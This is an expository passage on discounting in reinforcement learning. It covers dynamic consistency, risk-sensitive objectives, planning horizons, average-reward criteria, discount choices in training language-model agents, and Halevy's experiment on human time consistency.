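The optimizing MDP gives wrong values for policies that are not optimal. For example, never jumping lowers the value by 100 on both paths in this MDP, from 80 to −20 on the middle path and from 70 to −30 on the high path. The true losses are 80 on the middle path and 20 on the high path. An agent that had not discovered jumping, and could choose which of the two paths to start on, would therefore choose the middle one, although the high one is better by 50.

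Pitis finds that the loss in true utility is a linear function of the losses in the optimizing MDP across all states, but that a smaller loss in the MDP need not mean a smaller true loss. This matters because learning agents mostly follow suboptimal policies, and in hard environments they may never find an optimal one. A designer who fits a fixed γ to someone's preferences gets the right optimal policy, but changes that improve an agent's performance in the MDP may make it worse by those preferences.

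### Settling the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that maximising the expected sum of a reward signal can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) sought the exact conditions that preferences must satisfy for the hypothesis to be true. In their setup, an agent ranks probability distributions over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. The environment limits which histories can occur but is not part of the definition of a goal.

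The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone are enough to give every history h a utility u(h). One could then define the reward for each new transition (an observation followed by an action) as the change in utility that it brings. But this reward may depend on the entire history, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A be the distribution A with the transition t placed in front. For every t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

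1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

where ∼ means that the agent is indifferent. With γ(t) = 1, the two sides are fifty-fifty gambles over the same two histories, and the agent doesn't care which of them gets the delay. With γ(t) = 1/2, the proportions are two thirds and one third. Written in utilities, the axiom becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

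so putting t first shrinks every difference in utility by the same factor. Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of zero. Writing r(t) for the utility of the transition t on its own gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when such a reward and discount function exist. The reward is unique up to a choice of unit. The preferences also determine the discount factor, which designers usually choose.

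Bowling and colleagues present their axiom as a generalisation of earlier ones by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, who had built on Pitis. The newer framework is broader than Pitis's in two ways. It does not need Markov states, and it allows γ(t) = 1 throughout. Horizon continuity would normally exclude that case, which covers agents that maximise average reward. The newer framework is also narrower, because it does not allow a discount factor above 1, so neither result contains the other.

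### Why a varying factor can be consistent

By the product rule, a discount factor can change from step to step if the agent plans with the same factors it will later use. The factor can also depend on the state. For example, an agent might discount more steeply when tired, as long as it already uses the steeper factor for those steps when it plans while rested.

In general, let g(h) be the product of the factors that the agent has passed through in the history h. From the starting point, the value of a policy that continues after h is

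(discounted rewards already received) + g(h) × (value of the policy from the present state)

The first term and g(h) are the same for every continuation, so as long as g(h) is positive, the ranking of continuations is the same whether they are evaluated from the starting point or from the present. This is Lattimore and Hutter's condition, except that the multiplier depends on the path as well as the date. Date-based hyperbolic weights also fit this form if the state includes the date.

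*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) had already proposed discount factors of this kind for practical reasons. In its formalism, the factor depends on the state, the action and the next state, and lies between 0 and 1. A factor of 0 marks the end of an episode, so a program can treat episodic and continuing tasks in the same way, without adding an artificial final state.

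Her experiments with a simulated taxi show how much can depend on the details. The taxi must collect a passenger and deliver them. Each step costs 1, except for a successful pickup or drop-off, and turns cost slightly more, especially with the passenger on board. White compared three ways of dividing the task at the pickup:

| Discount factor | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 for the pickup, 0.99 elsewhere | delivers the passenger, total reward −7.7 |
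| 0 for the pickup | delivers the passenger, total reward −8 |
| 0 for being at the pickup point with the passenger on board | never delivers the passenger |

With a factor of 0 for the pickup, the taxi ignores which way it will be facing afterwards, so it makes more of the heavily penalized turns. In the third case, the taxi collects the passenger, then repeatedly drives away and comes back, because every return to the pickup point cancels all later penalties. The taxi is still keeping to its plan, since consistency guarantees that an agent will keep pursuing its objective even when, as here, the objective is wrong.

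In more recent work, the agent learns the discount factor. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to assign each state a factor between 0.900 and 0.999. This is meant to improve learning rather than to describe preferences more accurately, since a lower factor limits the spread of errors from states whose values are hard to estimate.

Training a network to set γ with the usual learning objective fails because the network can change the target it is trained to match. The objective is to reduce the gap between the value of a state and its target, which is the reward plus γ times the value of the next state. When Wang and colleagues trained a network this way on a navigation task, γ became almost constant, with a standard deviation across states of about 0.0014. Training the network instead to match rewards over several steps, discounted by a separate reference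 factor, raised the standard deviation to 0.022.

Adding the method to SAC, a standard algorithm, raised the score on a simulated humanoid from about 5,371 to 6,908. In the navigation task the reward hardly changed (28.25 against 27.82), while the average cost of unsafe behaviour fell from 52.5 to 29.4, though with a large spread. JD Logistics also ran the method for four weeks in a live recommender system, where Wang and colleagues report a significant improvement. Their convergence proof and the argument for consistency both apply only when the discount function stays fixed. An agent that is still learning its discount factors may rank the same plans differently as those factors change.

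### Risk aversion under geometric weights

Everything above assumes that the agent maximises an expected sum. Many designers want an agent that avoids risk, and a common choice is the entropic risk measure:

CE_β(X) = −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βX)]

This is the certain amount that the agent would accept in place of an uncertain total X. For small β it is roughly the mean of X minus β/2 times its variance, so a larger β makes the agent more risk-averse.

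Suppose the agent applies this measure to its total reward, discounted geometrically. At step t it has already collected a known amount C, and its remaining reward G, counted from step t, has weight γ^t. Then

CE_β(C + γ^t G) = C + γ^t × CE_βγ^t(G)

where the subscript on the right is β × γ^t. From the viewpoint of step 0, the agent should therefore make its choice at step t with a risk aversion of only βγ^t, because discounting has made the stakes smaller. If it uses β afresh at step t, it is more cautious than its original plan required. Geometric weights do nothing to prevent this.

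Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate the problem with an example that Stratton Jaquette published in 1976. At every second step, an agent with γ = 1/2 and β = 1 chooses between two gambles. The risky one is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. The safe one is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The values of the gambles, counted from the step of the choice, are:

| Risk aversion | Safe gamble | Risky gamble |
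|---|---|---|
| 1, as applied at step 0 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 1/4, as the original plan applies at step 2 | 1.26 | 1.52 |

The best plan at step 0 is to play safe once and take the risky gamble at every later step. An agent that applies β = 1 again at step 2 plays safe once more, still planning to gamble later, and never takes the gamble. By the measure it used at step 0, the original plan is worth about 1.64 and its actual behaviour about 1.53.

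The same thing can happen with a single goal. Moghimi and colleagues describe a grid on which an agent heads for one of six targets. One target gives a reward of 40 or 10 with equal probability at step 5, and another gives a certain reward of 20 at step 7. With γ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the uncertain target has the highest value of the six at step 0, at 4.65 compared with 4.19 for the certain one. When the agent recalculates at step 2 with the same β, the uncertain target is worth 6.51 and the certain one 6.55, so the agent changes course towards the certain reward.

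Moghimi and colleagues used the grid to show how discounting and risk aversion interact. They combined three levels of risk aversion with geometric and hyperbolic weights, and each of the six combinations led to a different target. With hyperbolic weights, the risk-neutral agent chose an earlier target than with geometric weights, but both risk-averse agents chose a later one. Whether an agent looks patient therefore depends on its risk aversion as well as its discount function.

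One of the two ways to restore consistency is for the agent to keep the objective of step 0 and reduce its risk aversion by a factor of γ at each step. The agent then has to know the current step, and its policy changes over time. Jaquette proved that in an environment with finitely many states, the best policy eventually stops changing. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) examines this property further. For other measures of risk, the agent may also need to know its running total of past rewards, called the stock.

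The alternative is to apply the risk measure one step at a time:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × CE_β(V of the next state) ]

This recursive form always has an optimal policy that depends only on the state. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) cites this as an advantage over the first approach, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adopts the recursive form. In Jaquette's example, the recursive agent chooses the safe option at every opportunity, as it planned from the beginning.

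The recursive agent has a different attitude to risk, however, and its valuation depends on when uncertainty resolves. Suppose that it will receive 0 or 4 at step 2 with equal probability, with γ = 1/2 and β = 1 as before. The prospect is worth 0.28 at step 0 if the agent will learn the outcome at step 1, but only 0.17 if it has to wait until step 2. Applying the measure to the whole discounted sum gives 0.38 in both cases. The recursive agent would give up some reward to learn the outcome early, even though it cannot use the information. This is one of the preferences that Kreps and Porteus had in mind, but a designer may not want an agent to have it.

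Without discounting, the two approaches coincide because βγ^t is always β. Exponential utility then fits the equation that Pitis derived. If U is the expected value of −e^(−β × total reward), an action with reward r multiplies the utility of whatever follows by e^(−βr). This multiplier corresponds to Γ and is above 1 whenever r is negative, so ordinary risk aversion can produce a discount factor above 1.

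### Is dynamic consistency a demand of rationality?

The usual defence of dynamic consistency is that others can exploit an agent that lacks it. Suppose Jaquette's agent is due to receive the safe gamble at step 2. At step 0 it would pay up to 0.06 to swap the safe gamble for the risky one. At step 2 it applies β = 1 again and would pay up to 0.43 to swap back. A trader who knew this could collect both payments and leave the agent with the gamble it started with.

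In a 1989 article on dynamic consistency, the economist Mark Machina objected to the use of such arguments to show that anyone who violates expected utility theory will also break their plans. He pointed out that this conclusion also requires consequentialism, the assumption that the agent evaluates its remaining options at each step as if the past had never happened. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the toss, the loser asks for another, arguing that the mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the winner the treat outright. If she ignored the past, she would have to agree every time and would never hand over the treat. But she remembers that she has already tossed the coin, so she gives the treat to the winner as planned.

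Machina kept consistency and gave up the requirement that agents start afresh at each decision, so he was not defending people who break their plans. The date-based hyperbolic agent similarly keeps consistency by giving up time invariance.

Peter Hammond had defended consequentialism a year earlier, arguing that only consequences that are still possible should count. One might add that a person who lets past risks affect present choices is like someone who finishes a bad meal because they have paid for it. One can also accept Machina's example and keep expected utility by treating "a treat after a fair toss" and "a treat without a toss" as different outcomes. But if any difference in history can count as a difference in outcome, expected utility theory rules out very little.

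Pitis's framework avoids the problem in a similar way. He treats two histories as the same state only if the agent ranks all later policies identically after both, so the mother's state would include whether she has tossed the coin. This can require an enormous number of states, even uncountably many in an environment that has only a few. The sixth axiom still excludes some agents. A delay-based hyperbolic agent violates it however finely one divides the states, because its ranking just before an action conflicts with its ranking just after.

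The philosopher Edward McClennen argued for resolute choice, in which an agent carries out a plan because it adopted that plan earlier, even if it would now choose differently. Critics doubt that a rational person can act against their present preferences. This is less difficult for an artificial agent, because its designer can have it store the date and compute the discount βγ^t.

Alcalá's impatient group member might still ask at step 5 why the first evaluation should have authority over the later ones. Dynamic consistency does not answer this, because it only requires the earlier and later rankings to agree. A hyperbolic agent choosing between 10 at step 5 and 16 at step 8 could satisfy it by keeping its original preference for the 16, or by adopting at step 0 the ranking it expects to have at step 5 and planning to take the 10.

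## Discounting and long planning horizons

An agent can be time-consistent whether its planning horizon is short or long. A reward ten steps away has a weight of about 0.001 if γ = 0.5 and 0.99 if γ = 0.999, yet an agent with either value keeps to its plans. The designer of a long-running agent therefore has to choose its horizon on other grounds and decide whether the horizon should change as the agent ages.

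### The half-value horizon

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures an agent's effective horizon by how long it takes for half of the remaining weight to pass. Let d(t) be the weight of date t in a date-based list, and let Γ(k) = d(k) + d(k + 1) + … be the total weight from step k onwards. The half-value horizon at step k is the smallest h for which

Γ(k + h) ≤ Γ(k)/2

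If every step gave the same reward, the next h steps would account for at least half of the agent's total discounted future reward.

With geometric weights, Γ(k + h) = γ^h × Γ(k), so the sum of the remaining weights halves after h = ln 2/ln(1/γ) steps, rounded up. For γ = 0.99 this is 0.693/0.01005, or 69 steps, whatever the agent's age. For power weights with p = 2, Hutter uses the almost identical weights 1/(t(t + 1)), because their sum from step k onwards is exactly 1/k. The sum from step k + h is 1/(k + h), which is half as large when h = k.

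| Weights | Horizon at step k | Step 10 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | constant | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | constant | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | constant | 693 | 693 | 693 |
| Power, t^(−2) | about k | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power, t^(−1.5) | about 3k | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Fixed lifetime of 1,000 steps | half of the steps left | 496 | 451 | 1 |

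Rewards beyond the half-value horizon still have some weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward 459 steps away has a weight of 1 per cent, so it can affect what the agent does now if it is large enough. Plain hyperbolic weights have no half-value horizon, because their sum is infinite.

### Constant and growing horizons

A consistent agent that treats every delay in the same way at every age must have geometric weights, which fix its horizon permanently. With any other consistent list, the agent treats the same delay differently at different ages, and its horizon usually changes too. (There are exceptions, such as weights that follow a seasonal pattern and halve from one year to the next.)

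With geometric weights, the designer has to choose a timescale in advance, and any horizon is too short for some task. For example, Hutter notes that looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. He finds power weights appealing because they avoid this choice, and remarks that people aged k seldom plan more than about k years ahead. But the designer still has to choose the exponent and the number at which the step count starts. If the count starts at 1, the agent is very shortsighted at first, whereas starting at 1,000 gives it an initial horizon of about 1,000 steps.

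Raising γ as the agent gets older lengthens its horizon but makes it inconsistent, just as lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.8 did in the earlier example. Power weights also make the agent more patient as it ages, but it stays consistent because at step 0 it already uses the weights that it will apply later.

### Why a geometric agent may stop exploring

A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each environment it might be in, updates these probabilities as it learns, and follows the plan with the highest expected discounted reward. It needs no separate rule for exploration because the value of a plan already includes the benefit of what the agent will learn. With geometric weights, however, that benefit is limited, so the agent may skip a useful test if it expects to lose more discounted reward by running the test than it would gain from the result.

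Suppose the agent can pull one of two levers at each step. Lever A always pays 0.5. Lever B either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the agent gives the better case a probability of p. A single pull of B would settle the question. Trying B once and then using the better lever beats staying with A if

p > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ)

For γ = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.091, so if p is 0.06, the agent never tries B. The agent learns nothing new from pulling A and its relative discount weights never change, so it makes the same choice forever. If B is the better lever, the agent loses 0.5 at every step. With γ = 0.99 the threshold drops to about 0.0099 and the agent tries B immediately. But for every γ below 1, some p is too small for the agent to ever try B.

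With the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), the threshold at step k is 1/(k + 2), which shrinks towards zero, so the agent eventually tries B however small p is. For p = 0.06, step 15 is the first at which testing B is better than never testing it. The best plan from the beginning is to test B at step 30, because until then each step of delay reduces the weighted probable loss from the test by more than it reduces the weighted possible gain.

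When payments are random, an agent can also get stuck with a worse lever after a good one fails several times in a row. An agent's regret is the total reward it misses by not always using the best lever. Lattimore and Hutter point out that in problems with random payments, the regret of a Bayesian agent with geometric weights grows in proportion to time. Other algorithms have regret that grows only logarithmically. Under certain conditions, the regret of a Bayesian agent with more farsighted weights also grows more slowly than time, so its average regret per step shrinks to zero.

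Hutter cites such a result for quadratic weights in ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can always recover from its mistakes. The guarantee may fail in other environments, and he notes that the real world is not ergodic because some losses, such as the loss of an arm, are permanent. Instead of using a growing horizon, a designer can also keep geometric weights and add a rule that makes the agent explore more. The geometric agent is right to stop exploring by its own weights, so its decision is a problem only for a designer who cares more about the distant future than the agent does.

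### Hutter's theorem on average and discounted value

Such a designer might judge the agent by its average reward over a long run. Let U(m) be the average of the first m rewards, and let V(k) be the discounted value at step k divided by Γ(k), which makes it a weighted average of the rewards still to come. Hutter proves that if U(m) and V(k) both approach limits as m and k grow, the two limits are equal. This holds for any bounded sequence of rewards from any environment, provided the weights are positive, never increase from one date to the next, and have a finite sum.

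One of the limits may exist without the other. Whether this can happen depends on how fast the agent's horizon grows, which Hutter measures here by the ratio Γ(k)/d(k). If the ratio grows at least in proportion to k, a limit for the average guarantees a limit for the discounted value. If it grows at most in proportion to k, the guarantee runs the other way. Power weights meet both conditions. His examples show what can go wrong with other weights:

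| Rewards | Average reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | geometric: alternates between 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ) |
| Runs of ones and zeros of lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | geometric: swings between almost 0 and almost 1; quadratic: 1/2 |
| Runs of ones and zeros of lengths 1, 2, 4, 8, … | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | weights 1/(t ln² t), with a horizon of about k²: 1/2 |

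In the second example, the runs eventually become far longer than a geometric agent's horizon, so the rewards within that horizon are almost all ones or almost all zeros. In the third example, the runs are so long that even the average over the agent's whole past keeps changing. The very farsighted weights average over more and more future runs, so the discounted value converges.

To prove the guarantee from average to discounted value, Hutter cuts the list of weights into flat layers. Layer j has height d(j) − d(j + 1) and covers every date up to j, so all rewards within a layer count equally and the layer contributes an ordinary average. If these averages are all within ε of their limit, V(k) is within

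[1 + 2(k − 1)d(k)/Γ(k)] × ε

of the same limit. The condition on the horizon stops the bracket from growing without bound. The heights must not be negative, which is why the weights may never increase. Without this requirement the theorem fails. An agent that gives odd steps a weight of zero values the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … at 0, although its average is 1/2.

The theorem compares two measures of the same stream of rewards. It does not imply that an agent maximising one will also maximise the other. The agent that never tries lever B has an average reward and a discounted value that are both 0.5, even if it could have had 1.

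### Tasks that need no discounting

Discounting is unnecessary if the total reward is finite without it, as in a task with a last step and bounded rewards. It is also unnecessary, and can be harmful, if costs end once the agent reaches a goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes an agent that must travel from one end of a line of six positions to the other. The paper's condition for failure corresponds to costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the five moves to the goal, and a cost of 1 for every step spent at the start. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 15 and staying at the start forever has infinite cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the goal costs 11.4 and staying forever costs 10, so the agent never leaves the start. It leaves only if the discount factor is above about 0.916.

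Legg and Hutter also propose doing without discounting and letting the environment's rewards encode any time preference. Lattimore and Hutter report one argument for this, which is that rewards can encode much more complicated preferences than any list of weights. For example, a reward could keep its full size until a deadline and then shrink at a rate that depends on why the agent was late. The environment can also reproduce geometric discounting by multiplying each reward by γ^t before giving it to the agent.

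An agent that gives every date the same weight is always time-consistent. But the requirement that later rewards shrink, which keeps their total finite, rules out many tasks, such as running a server that handles requests indefinitely and earns about as much tomorrow as today.

### Average reward and continuing tasks

For continuing tasks like this, the usual undiscounted objective is the average reward per step. *RVI-SAC* (2024) cites a 1962 result by David Blackwell that, above a critical discount factor, the best policy under geometric discounting also maximises the average reward. The critical value depends on the environment. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which it is about 0.8027, and an agent with a lower factor chooses a "printer loop" over a better alternative. A printer loop with a reward of 5 at every fifth step and an alternative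 with a reward of 20 at every tenth step reproduce this value. The alternative has twice the average reward, but its discounted value is higher only if γ⁵ is above 1/3.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting is unsuitable for continuing tasks with function approximation. Function approximation represents the agent's policy with a compact formula, such as a neural network, instead of a table with a separate entry for each state. With a table, some policy has the highest discounted value in every state at once. A compact formula often cannot represent that policy, and the best policy it can represent may differ from state to state.

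Suppose an agent starts in state A, moves to state B after one step and stays there. In A, pressing the left button pays 10 and the right button pays nothing. In B, the left button pays nothing and the right button pays 1 at every step. The agent's network cannot tell A from B, so it has to press the same button in both. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Average reward |
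|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always right | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Neither policy is better in both states, so neither is optimal under the usual definition. Choosing between them requires deciding how much each state matters. Naik and colleagues consider two main ways of doing this. One is to count only the start state, which favours the left button, where the agent earns 10 once and nothing afterwards. They object that the start state deserves no special treatment in a task that never ends, since the agent may never see it again.

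The other way is to weight each state by how often the agent visits it in the long run. The discount factor then has no effect on the ranking. If the agent begins in a state drawn from these long-run frequencies, its expected reward is the same average r̄ at every later step, so its discounted value is

r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ)

and the policy with the highest average reward wins for every γ. In practice γ still matters, because algorithms such as Q-learning do not maximise this weighted average. They choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state. Naik and colleagues give an example with a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps, where an agent with a small γ takes the 1. Raising γ above the critical value would solve this, but the designer usually doesn't know that value, and learning becomes unstable as γ approaches 1.

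The title of Naik and colleagues' paper is too strong. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) explains that the discounted objective is a single number for each policy once the probability of starting in each state is specified. Naik and colleagues know this and reject that objective as inappropriate, so the dispute is about what a designer should want. Someone who really does discount at 0.9 from the start should prefer the left button. Their criticism applies to designers who want good long-run performance and use discounting for convenience.

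A high discount factor may also be good enough for those designers. According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), this works particularly well if the best action has a much higher value than the alternatives, though that gap can collapse over long horizons. There is some evidence in favour of average-reward methods. *EVAL* (2025) reports that earlier studies found that they outperformed discounted methods on simulated robots, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adopts average reward because of Naik and colleagues' argument. But *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) points out that few deep learning algorithms exist for this objective.

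Average reward has a drawback too: it ignores anything that happens only a finite number of times. An agent that could tell A from B would earn the same average of 1 whether or not it first collected the 10. It could even waste its first million steps without lowering its average.

### Objective or learning device

Much of the disagreement comes from using the discount factor for two purposes. In their AdaGamma paper, Wang and colleagues distinguish a discount factor that is part of the objective from one that only helps an algorithm estimate values. If the designer wants to maximise an undiscounted or long-horizon total, a γ of 0.99 or 0.995 makes the estimates less variable but biases them.

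A smaller γ can greatly reduce the noise in the discounted total. If every reward contains independent noise with a variance of 1, the noise in the total has a variance of 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 50 for γ = 0.99 and 5 for γ = 0.9. For an action that affects only the next few rewards, the larger γ adds noise and almost no information. With limited data, an agent trained with the smaller γ may therefore do better even when its performance is measured with the larger one.

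In other tasks, the agent learns exactly what its discount factor tells it and disagrees with its designer. Suppose the designer values rewards with γ = 0.99 but trains the agent with γ = 0.8. In the choice between 10 at step 5 and 16 at step 8, their values are:

| | 10 at step 5 | 16 at step 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Designer, at step 0 | 9.51 | 14.76 |
| Agent, at step 0 | 3.28 | 2.68 |
| Designer, at step 5 | 10.00 | 15.52 |
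| Agent, at step 5 | 10.00 | 8.19 |

The agent plans to take the 10 and takes it, so it would pass a test of time consistency. The designer still loses 5.25, measured by the weights of step 0. More training would not help, because the agent already acts optimally by its own weights.

Some methods reduce noise without changing the objective. The PPO algorithm commonly uses a second parameter, λ, when it estimates how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. If V(t) is the estimated value at step t, the estimate is

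δ(t) + γλδ(t + 1) + (γλ)²δ(t + 2) + …, with δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

With γ = 1 and accurate value estimates, every term after the first averages to zero, so λ affects only the noise. If the estimates are inaccurate, λ also affects the bias. It does not make later rewards less desirable, whereas a γ below 1 does, even when the estimates are perfect.

### Discounting in the training of language-model agents

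Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually leave rewards undiscounted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says γ = 1 is common because episodes are short sequences of tokens. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) justifies the choice as a way to avoid penalizing long answers for their length, and uses λ to control noise.

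The reward often arrives only at the end of an answer. With γ = 0.99 per token, a reward after 1,000 tokens would have a weight of about 0.00004 at the start. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) discusses starting with γ below 1 and gradually raising it to 1, but describes this as impractical, partly because the scale of the rewards would keep changing during training.

Agents that use tools work over many turns, and the developer has to decide what counts as a step. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) describes three options: treating each token, each response or the whole interaction as one action. Many developers choose the whole interaction so that they can use GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. This fixes γ at 1, since an interaction with a single step contains no delay. *EPO* (2025) also uses γ = 1 for agents in two multi-turn environments. One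 exception is *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025), which discounts rewards from turn to turn.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, tested the choice directly. They trained models of three sizes on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks across simulated apps and automatic checks determine whether it has succeeded. Their method, ProCredit, rewards each turn for the additional checks that it passes. They leave returns undiscounted because every attempt has a maximum number of turns, so the total is finite. They also tested GiGPO, an earlier method with a default γ of 0.95. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on the easier of two test sets, averaged over three training runs:

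| Method | Parameters | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCredit | 4 billion | 68.5 | 71.5 |
| ProCredit | 9 billion | 68.2 | 78.2 |
| ProCredit | 35 billion | 65.1 | 78.7 |
| GiGPO | 4 billion | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| GiGPO | 9 billion | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| GiGPO | 35 billion | 57.0 | 74.4 |

Agents trained with γ = 1 did better in all six comparisons, and the gap grows with model size for both methods. But three runs are few, and the discounted ProCredit results varied widely between runs at the two larger sizes. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to a "length tax". With γ = 0.95, the first turn of a successful attempt gets a credit of 0.63 for the final success if the attempt takes 10 turns, but only 0.23 if it takes 30. At the two smaller sizes, the discounted ProCredit agents took 9 and 20 per cent fewer turns than agents trained with GRPO, and the lost accuracy was mainly on medium and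 hard tasks.

A preference for speed can lower accuracy even if the agent learns perfectly. Suppose a careful method succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes 30 turns, while a hasty one succeeds half the time and takes 15. With γ = 0.95, the careful method is worth 0.20 at the first turn and the hasty one 0.24. Without discounting, the values are 0.9 and 0.5.

Other developers discount because they want shorter solutions. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50, with feedback on whether the number was higher or lower. Smaller values of γ led to fewer guesses and moved the model towards binary search, which halves the range each time. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts the reward for a correct answer by the number of reasoning tokens, but not the rewards for correct formatting. Its models gave much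 shorter answers to mathematics problems at about the same accuracy. The method is based on Blackwell's theory. If γ is close enough to 1, the best discounted policy is still among the most accurate, and discounting only favours the shorter of two equally accurate solutions.

Discounting seems to help when extra steps are wasted and to hurt when the task needs them. This evidence comes from research papers, which do not show what the largest developers use for the models they release.

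### What the training discount leaves open

The discount factor γ determines how much credit an action receives for later rewards during training, but the finished model may not discount future outcomes at the same rate. Other parts of training can have the same effect as a lower γ. Liu and colleagues note that developers who use GRPO adjust the maximum number of turns to make their agents efficient. A model trained with γ = 1 and a tight turn limit may therefore favor quick results as strongly as one trained with a lower γ and no limit.

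Even perfect training would not determine a single discount factor for the model. In the printer example, every γ above 0.8027 leads to the same behaviour, so an agent trained with γ = 0.9 and one trained with γ = 0.999 could be identical. They might still act differently in a new situation, but that would be because they generalised differently, not because the training rewards determined the difference.

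Training steps also differ from the delays that matter after training. Each step is a token or a turn, not a day or a year, and the rewards end with the episode. Taken literally, γ = 1 in a 40-turn episode describes an agent with a fixed lifetime, whose half-value horizon starts at 20 turns and shrinks as the episode proceeds. Such an agent would be indifferent to everything after the last turn. But a model might instead learn to care about the lasting results of its work, since both motives can produce the same actions within an episode. It has also learned from a great deal of human writing about saving, waiting and impatience before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers therefore need to measure directly whether it would recommend $100 today or $110 next month.

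## Testing people and language models for time consistency

To find out whether a person would keep to a plan, a researcher has to ask them on two different days to choose between payments on the same two dates. Asking once whether they prefer $100 today or $110 next month measures only their patience.

### What a test must contain

Suppose a researcher looks for the smallest payment that someone would accept in place of $100 a week earlier. Three questions are enough to check stationarity, time consistency and time invariance. The table gives the answers of four agents that value money in proportion to its amount and measure delay in weeks:

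| Agent | Asked in week 0: $100 now or more in week 1 | Asked in week 0: $100 in week 4 or more in week 5 | Asked in week 4: $100 now or more in week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, wants 7% more per week | $107 | $107 | $107 |
| Geometric, but the 7% has risen to 10% by week 4 | $107 | $107 | $110 |
| Hyperbolic by delay, κ = 0.1 | $110 | $107.14 | $110 |
| Hyperbolic from a fixed start, κ = 0.1 | $110 | $107.14 | $107.14 |

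Stationarity requires the first and second answers to match, time consistency the second and third, and time invariance the first and third.

In week 0, the two hyperbolic agents make the same choices as each other, and so do the two geometric ones. If the later payment is $108, both hyperbolic agents plan to wait for it, but in week 4 the delay-based one takes the $100 instead. A static test, done on a single day, can therefore show a failure of stationarity but not a failure of time consistency. Detecting a failure of time consistency requires a dynamic test, in which the researcher later repeats the question about the same dates.

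### Halevy's experiment

Halevy put these three questions to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each list had twelve lines, and each line was a choice between $100 at the sooner date and an amount between $99 and $110 a week later. The line at which a student switched to the later payment showed how much they wanted for waiting. Since the students had to attend class every week anyway, collecting a later payment took no extra effort.

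In the main experiment, the students knew that they would choose again in week 4 and that a coin toss would decide which set of answers counted. This gave them a reason to take both sets seriously, but also a reason to answer the same way twice as a hedge. In a second treatment, with a gap of five weeks, Halevy did not tell students what the second part would contain and paid them for it only according to their later answers. In both versions, he paid a few students in each class according to their answers about $100 and the rest according to similar lists about $10.

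After Halevy excluded students who missed the second part or gave certain irregular answers, such as switching back and forth within a list, the $100 lists gave these results:

| Properties that a student's answers satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Second treatment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 3 |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 12 |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 6 |
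| None | 24 | 16 |

About 48 per cent of the students in the main experiment and 42 per cent in the second treatment were time-consistent, meaning that their switching points matched exactly. Halevy also used a weaker standard that allowed a difference of one line, because a student may have been indifferent on the line where they switched. By that standard, 60 and 56 per cent were consistent. The similar results in the two groups suggest that hedging did not produce much of the consistency in the main experiment.

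The static test predicted the results of the dynamic test poorly. Judging the 117 students by their week 0 answers alone would have misclassified 40 of them. Of these, 25 had stationary preferences but changed their choices, and 15 had non-stationary preferences but kept to their choices.

Present bias, an extra preference for immediate rewards, explains only part of the inconsistency. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 had become less patient by week 4 and 24 had become more patient, a split that could easily arise by chance. Only three students in the main experiment and five in the second treatment fitted the textbook pattern, in which someone has the same preferences at every date but is more patient about distant payments, and so abandons the plan to wait.

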